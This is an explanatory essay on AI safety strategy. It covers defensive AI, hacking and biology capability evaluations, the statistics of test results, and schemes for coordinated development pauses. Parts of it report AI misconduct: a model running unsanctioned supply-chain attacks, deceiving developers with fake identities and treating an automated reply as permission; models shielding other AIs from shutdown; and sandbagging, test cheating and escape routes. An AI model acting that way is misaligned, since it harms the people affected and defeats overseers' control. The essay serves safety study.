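An AI system that had escaped its developer would need money for servers, and probably people to do things for it in the physical world. It might earn the money by writing software or trading shares. If safe systems of similar ability already did that work cheaply, the escaped system would earn less and have less to offer potential helpers. This competition only works if safe systems are widespread and about as capable as unsafe ones, and if customers can tell them apart.

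Competition does nothing to prevent theft or extortion, and an unsafe system can sell services that a safe one refuses to provide. Excessive caution in safe systems makes this worse by leaving honest customers to less careful suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that AI models had refused a large share of many security professionals' requests, which is partly why OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model.

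The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the general idea behind this kind of competition in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an unaligned AI could use a strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could copy it with an analogous strategy and gain about as much. The influence they gain must be flexible, meaning that they can decide later what to use it for. If the assumption is true, and unaligned systems hold 1% of the world's resources while people with safe systems hold the other 99%, the people should end up with roughly 99% of the influence.

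Christiano discusses several ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to build aligned systems as capable as the unaligned ones, and so may be unable to carry out the strategies they want to copy. Another is that many people care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI might, so they would spend resources that the AI would invest. He thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage. In the comments under his essay, he adds that people may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time, even if aligned AI is available.

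Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objects in the same comments that a safe system which defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. People may also be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replies that the user could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence and keep the user in control of it, and let the system choose the means. Dai suspects that Christiano assumes narrow instructions when arguing that the system is safe and broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Network defence has a similar trade-off because a defender that asks permission at every step is easier to control but may be too slow to stop an attack.

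The assumption also concerns influence, which is not the same as safety. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them. If an unaligned system released a deadly virus, a safe system could not protect anyone by copying that strategy. People would need vaccines, clean air and food, while the unaligned system would need none of these. Safe systems with equal resources can therefore protect people only where defence is about as easy as attack.

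### Finding dangerous projects

Governments could use safe systems to look for undeclared AI projects. A large project leaves traces in records of chip sales, power consumption and hiring, and in satellite images. An AI system can compare far more of this data than human analysts can, and show inspectors where to look first. Rival developers could also agree to let an AI system inspect each other's work, on condition that it reports only signs of danger and reveals no trade secrets.

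Safe AI systems can't help a government find dangerous projects without data, such as records of who bought the chips. Developers can also hide a project inside a data centre that has an ordinary business purpose, and more efficient training methods will leave fewer traces. False alarms may be even worse than missed projects, because a government that trusts one might sabotage or attack a harmless project. Analysts therefore need to see the evidence behind a warning and check it by other means before anyone acts on it.

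### Hardening society

Hardening means arranging networks, institutions and physical infrastructure so that a successful attack does less damage. It helps even when defenders haven't found every flaw or every dangerous project. At a conference covered by Infosecurity Magazine, Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec advised organisations to assume that attackers will get in. He would block any unapproved program, give each AI agent only the permissions it needs, and tie every action by an agent to a named person. An intruder who takes over one agent then can't do much with it.

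Outside computing, operators can keep dangerous equipment off the internet and require several people to approve any hazardous step, so that an AI system would have to deceive or bribe all of them. These measures help, but neither is reliable by itself. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Defenders also have a huge amount to protect, including water supplies, power stations, laboratories and weapons. Hardening these against known threats may not work against a weapon based on new science.

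Countries may have a selfish reason to do this work anyway. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become normal, as accidents are in other complex technologies. A country that adopts AI later but loses less to such incidents could then end up ahead of one that adopted it first. The argument mostly concerns harms well short of catastrophe, but some of the same preparations, such as backup systems and practised recovery plans, would help in a much worse attack.

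### Whether people can trust the defender

The main objection to relying on AI systems for defence is that they may be unsafe themselves. A system that can find the flaws in a hospital's network can also use them to attack the hospital. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which also supplies models to defenders. As in the ten-developer example, a defending system may have the same hidden flaw as the system it opposes. Researchers have found that some AI systems will protect other AI systems from being shut down, even when nobody has told them to. A misaligned defender could report that an infected network is clean, or hide a new flaw in a patch.

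How much people have to trust a defensive AI system depends on what they let it do. Engineers can read and test a patch before releasing it, so they can get useful repairs from a system they only partly trust. This review slows repairs, but skipping it requires more trust in the system. Live defence requires far more trust, because a system that disconnects machines during an attack may cause serious damage before a person can check its decision. A second system from another developer can check the decision quickly, but it may miss mistakes if both systems have the same faults.

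A defender doesn't always have to be as capable as the attacker, because it can see the source code, record everything that happens on its own network and disconnect machines. It can also find many flaws cheaply. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that the company depthfirst spent about $1,000 on an AI agent that found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. But Anthropic says that publicly available models may miss the most sophisticated flaws, and a monitor much weaker than the attacker may not recognise an attack at all. Defenders will therefore sometimes need models close to the most capable in existence, which would be very dangerous if stolen.

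Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed in his 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that a network of independent non-profit laboratories develop AI to defend humanity against rogue systems, under democratic and international oversight. With nothing to sell, these laboratories would have less reason to hurry. If one of them lost control of its system, or a government seized it, the others could still oppose that system.

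In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is working on Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. Before another AI system acts, Scientist AI could estimate how likely the action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. A system without goals would have no motive to deceive its users, which would remove much of the worry about trusting it. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the most capable agents.

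Bengio's laboratories would also need roughly as many chips and staff as the leading companies, and governments would probably have to pay for them. In the ten-developer example, each laboratory that built a system that powerful would become another developer with its own chance of causing a catastrophe. The network would make the world safer only if its defences removed more risk than its systems added.

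## How capability evaluations identify a dangerous system

A sensible decision to stop an AI system, or to rely on one as a defender, requires knowing what the system can do. Capability evaluations are the main way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI publishes enough about its hacking tests for an outsider to follow one from beginning to end.

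### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with a harm the testers want to rule out. In this case, the harm is an AI system taking over an organisation's whole computer network without human help. Criminals could use such a system against many companies at once, and an escaped system could use the same skills to get computers to run on.

AISI can't have a model attack a real company, so it needs tasks that simulate such attacks. It started with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a small target and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are unrealistic and fairly simple, and that they hardly represent the monitoring a real attacker has to get past. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many connected machines. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company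 network that takes 32 steps to take over. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do this, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They connect the model to a scaffold (software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again), tell it explicitly to attack, and limit how many tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. Each attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens.

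The evaluators then count how many steps each model completes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The average is worth recording because success on a long chain of steps can appear abruptly. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps in 3% of attempts. At 97% per step it completes them in 38% of attempts, and at 99% in 72%. Testers can therefore treat a rising average as a warning before they see the first complete takeover.

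Somebody has to compare the score with a threshold before it becomes a finding. Suppose a developer has promised to treat a model as dangerous once it can take over a well-defended network in one attempt in ten. Three successes in ten on The Last Ones would not show that the model had crossed that threshold, because the test has no defenders and never penalizes the model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

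The last step is therefore to judge how closely the tasks resemble the harm, which the score alone doesn't show. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its model Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

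OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking capabilities, as OpenAI's own safety rules define them. "Cannot rule out" is a strict standard because a model counts as dangerous once its developer can no longer show that it is unable to do the harm, even if nobody has shown that it is able.

### Capability before inclination

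Evidence that a model can't take over a network covers both misuse and misalignment, because the model won't do so on a criminal's orders, by mistake or on its own initiative. Evidence of good behaviour covers less, because a thief who copies the weights can train that behaviour away. Capability is also easier to demonstrate than consistent good behaviour, which no number of well-behaved runs can prove. Testers can tell a model to do its best, and one genuine success proves that it has the ability.

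A model may be able to do something dangerous without trying to do it unprompted, as AISI found in its tests of self-replication. AISI gives models simplified versions of the tasks a system would have to complete to copy itself onto other computers without help. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. For a model whose weights might be stolen, the rise to 60% is the more important finding, because a thief could instruct the model to copy itself. The chance of a real escape is still lower than 60%, because every step would have to work in succession and the model would have to get past cloud companies' checks on who is paying.

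AISI's later evidence about inclination, reported in September 2026, is less comforting. It came from simulations in which AISI counted how often models attacked targets outside their assignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI explicitly limited the assignment to a list of local components.

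The zero for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that it is better behaved, because a completed attack takes both ability and inclination, and a less able model may just fail halfway. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither of the older models ever did. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It says the main limitation is that Astra may have acted differently after spotting signs of a simulation. The 29.2% rate therefore applies only to this set-up, and the rate in ordinary use is unknown.

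Karnofsky foresaw much of this difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He lists four reasons why testing AI safety is unlike testing car safety, where a test crash gives engineers a pretty good idea of what a real crash would do.

- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. If a developer changes its training method and then sees less deception, the system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at working out when they would catch it.
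- **The King Lear problem.** Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given away his kingdom. An AI system might behave well for as long as people can switch it off, and people can't run a clean test of what it would do afterwards.
- **The lab mice problem.** Researchers can't study serious deception in systems too weak to attempt it, much as doctors can learn only so much about people from mice.
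- **The first contact problem.** Systems far more capable than people might act in ways that nobody has thought of testing for.

Holden Karnofsky's "lab mice problem" is that current AI systems may be too weak to show the dangerous behavior researchers need to study. It has eased since he wrote, because researchers can now study a model that invents identities to fool software developers. His "King Lear problem" remains: a system that behaves well under human control may not do so once it is free of that control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

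Capability tests mostly avoid the King Lear problem, since a system's skill at hacking doesn't depend on who is in charge. They don't entirely avoid the Armstrong problem, because a system could do badly on the tests on purpose. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but as of late 2025 it had no evidence that they do it unprompted.

### What a run of failures can rule out

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model fails a task 30 times out of 30. If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a rate above 10% is unlikely. But a rate of 5% is quite possible, since a model with that rate would fail all 30 attempts about 21% of the time.

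If a system fails all n attempts at a task, the highest success rate that testers can't exclude with 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than a few dozen attempts, 3/n is close enough.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AISI's trends report mostly uses 10 repeats of each task per model. A model that fails a single task all ten times could still have a true success rate of one in four, although failure across dozens of similar tasks is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

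An attacker may make far more attempts than the testers did. A model with a 1% success rate has a 74% chance of failing all 30 attempts in a test, but a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99^1000) of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 on a harder range than The Last Ones. A thousand such runs would cost $168,000, which a well-organised criminal group could afford.

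This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. A model that lacks essential knowledge will fail every time for the same reason. Defenders may also notice the first few attempts and fix the vulnerability. But an attacker can learn from each failure and improve the next attempt, which the testers' fixed procedure may not allow.

### Harder ranges and longer tasks

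Successes in a small number of attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain. The results below come from AISI, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column shows the true success rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

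| Model | Range | Attempts solved | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
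| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The increase from 3 to 6 successes between the two Mythos checkpoints could be due to chance, since two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence that it had improved.

Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, is the closest of these ranges to a well-defended network. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems, but it planted no attack route for them to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run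 took 15.4 hours.

Chance is no longer a serious explanation for 12 successes in 12 attempts, so the remaining question is whether the range resembles a real company. Help Net Security lists many differences. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' main security features. No security team was watching, and a wrongly configured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said that Zero Energy may be more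 secure than many real networks.

The model's success rate is high enough to meet the hypothetical threshold of one attempt in ten. The only remaining argument that the model falls below the threshold is that the test had no defenders. To make that argument, a developer would have to show that a security team would stop the model at least nine times in ten, which AISI has not tested.

A range tests a model on one long task. To track progress over years, AISI and METR, a research non-profit, estimate time horizons. They work out how long a human expert would take on each of many tasks, record which ones a model completes, and calculate the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

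In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software engineering. The difference matters for planning safeguards, because a horizon that doubles every eight months grows about threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold.

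Both organisations are running out of tasks that are long enough. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR said in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level Mythos Preview had already reached. A measured horizon near the limit of the tasks is best read as a minimum.

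### How a dangerous system gets a low score

Evaluations most often underestimate a model because of weak elicitation, which in its simplest form means setting the token limit too low. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have given Mythos Preview zero out of ten. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

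In AISI's data, a task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of a model's tokens, an hour's work uses millions, and a week's work would use billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are also the closest to a real attack. AISI notes that until recently many models got stuck early and extra budget was mostly wasted. Even now, a larger budget helps mainly where a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking and programming. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

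Faults in the test can also hide an ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and broken tools among 6,390 transcripts of test runs. A model that declines to attack, or whose tools crash, gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how to attack, so somebody has to read the transcripts to tell these cases apart.

People may make a model more capable after it is tested. AISI found that, in late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised models' average success rate on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. Later checkpoints of the same model can also be unexpectedly more capable, as Mythos Preview showed within weeks. A developer that tests only once, before release, and finds its model just below a threshold has good reason to expect that users will soon raise its capabilities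 above that threshold. Thresholds therefore need a safety margin, and developers need to test again when tools improve.

Tests also go out of date. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts. Once a model gets everything right, testers know that it is above the top of the scale but not how far above. Some tests still have room. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, in which Astra did much better than an older model on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the "Elite" ones. (Irregular is a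 security company that tests AI models.)

A system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so that it looks safer in the results than it will be later.

Evaluations also sometimes overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that gets the answer by a shortcut scores higher than its skill at the intended task justifies, though some shortcuts take considerable skill too. The router fault in Zero Energy also made that range easier than AISI intended.

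Testers also cannot correct for these problems by pushing every model as hard as possible, because the tests themselves can be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Realistic tests with safeguards off are the most informative, but they also need the strongest containment.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

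Biology tests resemble the real harm much less closely than hacking tests do, since a hacking test can use a simulated network. The concern in biology is that a person without scientific training might make a dangerous virus with an AI model's help, but most of the evidence comes from written tests because they are cheap and safe. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure called viral recovery. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean 54% of the AI group had.

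A good plan still has to be carried out in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together imitate building a virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

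This trial shows that a large advantage in writing plans need not become a large advantage in carrying them out, at least for beginners who lack manual skill. AI models may still help, however. Only nine of 153 people finished, so even a doubling of the success rate would be hard to detect, and the models dated from mid-2025. A regulator who set a threshold on the written test alone might have restricted models that made little practical difference, but a trial of this kind takes months to run and analyse, so relying on it alone might mean missing the next generation of models.

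### What a result can justify

A wrong evaluation result wastes some money if it leads only to more tests, but it can do serious harm if it triggers coercion, such as a court order against a developer or an attack on a foreign data centre.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the systems regulators test are dangerous, and that the test flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Although the test sounds accurate, only 27% of the systems it flags are dangerous, and it misses two dangerous ones.

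Whether 27% is enough depends on what the regulators plan to do. Let p be the probability that a flagged system is dangerous, F the harm done by acting against a harmless system, and M the loss that acting would prevent if the system is dangerous. Acting makes sense when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). If M is 100 and a month's delay does 1 unit of harm, delay is worthwhile at any probability above about 1%. If the action is a military strike that might start a war, and F is also 100, the probability has to exceed 50%. A 27% probability is therefore high enough to justify delaying a release but too low to justify the strike.

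A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were also as accurate, 87% of the systems that failed both would be dangerous. Rerunning the same test can repeat its errors. AISI could have rerun Zero Energy a hundred times without correcting the router, whereas another organisation with its own range would probably not have made the same mistake.

Setting M at human extinction can mislead, because it makes the required probability close to zero for almost any action, however destructive. Severe action can itself cause a catastrophe, so F may be enormous too, which raises the required probability. M also counts only the loss that the action would prevent, and this is small if the developer keeps a backup of the weights in another country. A smaller M raises the required probability further. People who disagree about using force often agree about the test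 results but disagree about F and M.

A false alarm mainly harms the developer and its customers, while a missed danger harms everyone. A developer that tests its own system therefore has a motive not to try hard to draw out dangerous capabilities, and a rival has a motive to exaggerate them. Both are reasons for an outside body to run the tests and publish its budget, the number of attempts it made and the faults it found.

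Capability evaluations require access to the system. The incautious developer who most worries Karnofsky may refuse it, and a secret project won't request testing. Evaluators must then use the models they have tested to infer what such a project could build. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the hacking skill of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. A year earlier, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. On that basis, Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. This forecast is reason enough to patch software and rehearse recovery now, but it isn't evidence that any particular data centre holds such a model.

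## How a failed evaluation could bind all developers

A failed evaluation can bind other developers only if people have decided in advance which results trigger a halt, who has to halt, and who checks that they do. Without such rules, a company that finds its model can take over a well-defended network is free to stop or carry on, and it can keep the result from its rivals.

### Promises by a single developer

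The first designs bound one company at a time. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to stop development if a system shows a specified capability before specified safeguards are in place. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will develop nothing more capable until the model refuses such requests and criminals can't steal its weights to train the refusals away.

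Painter (2025), METR's policy director, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that METR developed this approach in early 2023 with advice from Paul Christiano and others. Anthropic adopted it later that year and called its version a responsible scaling policy, where scaling means training larger models with more data and compute. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies began to promise similar policies, and up to 20 had done so by February 2025.

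Painter thinks these policies change how a company spends its money. Managers who regard security as good publicity tend to neglect it, but once they have promised to delay the next model until its safeguards are finished, they have a commercial reason to hire people to finish them. This may be very expensive for a small company. Some developers near the front of the field have fewer than 30 employees and might have to move everyone from research to security.

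Under a scaling policy, the company controls the tests, interprets the results and words its own promise. Painter wanted outside researchers to check the tests, because a company can easily present a few exploratory tests as if they showed the limit of its model's abilities. Even if the company keeps its promise, the promise doesn't bind other developers.

### Why neither of two developers pauses alone

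Suppose two developers, A and B, learn that models like theirs can do something dangerous, and each has to decide whether to pause. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting its profits and its share of the danger. A's score comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B pauses, A scores 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A scores −1 by pausing and 0 by continuing. Whatever B does, A scores higher by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and score 0, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

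This is another prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of these companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

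A penalty can change the developers' choice. Suppose a developer that continues loses 2 points if caught, and the chance of being caught is p, so the expected penalty is 2p. If B pauses, A now scores 4 − 2p by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores −2p by continuing and −1 by pausing. In both cases, pausing is better only if inspectors catch violations more than half the time (p > 1/2).

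Continuing gains a developer one point in either case, so the expected penalty has to exceed 1 to deter it. A penalty of 10 would therefore work with any detection rate above 10%. If the penalty is less than 1, it fails even when inspectors catch every violation. The temptation to continue can also grow during a pause. If a very profitable new model raises the score for continuing alone from 4 to 8, a penalty of 2 is no longer enough, because even a developer certain of getting caught scores 6 by continuing and 3 by pausing.

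Some developers may need no penalty. Suppose A is so worried about the danger that continuing alone is worth only 2 to it. A then prefers to pause if B does, so it only needs to be confident that B will. If q is the chance that B pauses, A can expect 4q − 1 from pausing and 2q from continuing, so it pauses if q is above 1/2. Anthropic has described its position in roughly these terms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Reliable verification may be enough for such a company. But, as with Magma, rivals can't see the company's motives, so a joint scheme probably needs penalties as well.

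### Coordinated pausing

Felstead calls the five-step plan in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) the most developed proposal for a joint pause.

1. Somebody tests the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
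3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and makes it safer. Other developers take the same precautions where they apply.
5. The developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold.

Every new failure starts the sequence again. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the authority.

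| Version | Who tests | Who tells other developers | Who checks compliance | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Developers or outsiders | The developer, by publishing results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
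| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Public pressure is the easiest version to introduce, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others, because a single developer that ignored the pressure might cause severe harm. They doubt that companies would sign a pausing agreement, and a company that did sign could still break it and pay the fine. They think a shared auditor is the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. The auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone and could check from inside a company whether it had stopped. In the long run they want a legal duty to pause, because a decision this important should involve a democratic government. But they expect legislation to be slow and companies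 to lobby for weak rules.

Alaga and Schuett list five obstacles that could defeat the scheme. The first is competition law, and the second is the difficulty of enforcing a pause. The third is that a developer might have one version of a model tested and release another. An auditor could catch this by computing a hash of the tested weights and having the cloud provider compare it with a hash of the model being run. The fourth is that developers might train models to pass the tests without making them safer, which is harder if the auditor keeps some tests secret. The fifth is that some safety research also makes models more capable, so capabilities might keep advancing during a pause for safety work. Limiting the compute available for that work would help. Alaga and Schuett consider disagreement about the tests, nervous investors and the protection of trade secrets less serious.

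A false alarm also does much more damage under coordinated pausing, where it stops every developer, than under separate if-then commitments, where it stops only one. Suppose that ten developers each test two harmless models a year, and that the test wrongly fails 5% of harmless models. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a model had to fail a second, independent test with the same error rate before the other developers stopped, the yearly chance of a false alarm stopping all ten would fall to about 5%. The first failure could still stop the model's own developer at once, since waiting for confirmation would only add to the danger.

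### Who tests and who hears the result

Developers know their own models best, and some say this lets them draw out better performance than outsiders can. But a company that may lose billions of dollars if its model fails a test has a conflict of interest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to divide the work. Private auditors could run routine tests that need no more access than an ordinary user has. Public bodies with security clearance would run tests that require access to the weights or concern the gravest risks.

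Several auditors would be more likely than one to discover an unexpected danger, but they would also make it harder to agree on a common threshold and create an opportunity for abuse. Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A leading developer might also want a pause, to keep its rivals from advancing. A shared auditor that chooses its own tests and publishes its methods makes both kinds of abuse harder.

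The auditor also has to decide how much to tell the other developers. They need enough detail to judge whether their own models might have the same capability, but a full description could help them reproduce it. A public announcement would pressure companies that hadn't joined the scheme, but criminals would also learn from it which company's weights are worth stealing. An auditor who knows all the models can avoid much of this risk by telling each developer only which of its projects must stop.

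### What has to stop

Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop training and releasing the failed model and similar ones. The halt on training would include fine-tuning finished models. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use, which they can't do once they have published the weights. They would stop publishing related research, but Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should stop the research itself.

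The proposal doesn't define a "similar" model, although most of its effect on other companies depends on that definition. Models can resemble each other in design, size, training data or compute. Under a narrow definition, a rival can change one detail and continue with a nearly identical model, while a broad one might stop work on a harmless weather-prediction model because another model failed a hacking evaluation. Testing the rivals' models for the capability that triggered the pause would be fairer than guessing from their design, but their developers would have to stop until the results came in.

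A pause that covers only large training runs may just delay progress. Developers could keep improving their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when the pause ends. If every six months better methods double what a developer can achieve with the same chips, a year's pause ends with a fourfold jump. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the restrictions to slow research into new capabilities, too.

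Companies also use their models to develop the next ones, so a model can speed up AI progress before anyone outside the company can use it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced an experimental rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the field, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. A joint pause would need a similar restriction with no fixed end date.

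### Who ends the pause

Developers whose models haven't failed will want to resume first, and if each developer decides for itself, the pause may end within days. A joint decision by the companies would be more consistent, but it is legally risky for rivals to agree on when to return to the market. An auditor or regulator could decide for all of them without that legal risk.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher threshold for resuming than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. One reason to do so is that a dangerous model could eventually pass by luck if its developer may try again after every small repair. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each time, the repairs achieve nothing, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The auditor should therefore use new tests each time and take earlier failures into account.

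With a time limit, companies know the pause will end, but it may end while the danger remains. A safety condition avoids this, but if nobody knows how to meet it, the pause becomes a permanent ban. Some rules combine the two. In the same November announcement, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic judges that progress itself, but in a joint scheme an auditor could apply the same kind of rule to everyone, with a minimum period, a condition for resuming, and a date by which the auditor must either end the pause or publish reasons for extending it.

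### Whether companies may agree to pause

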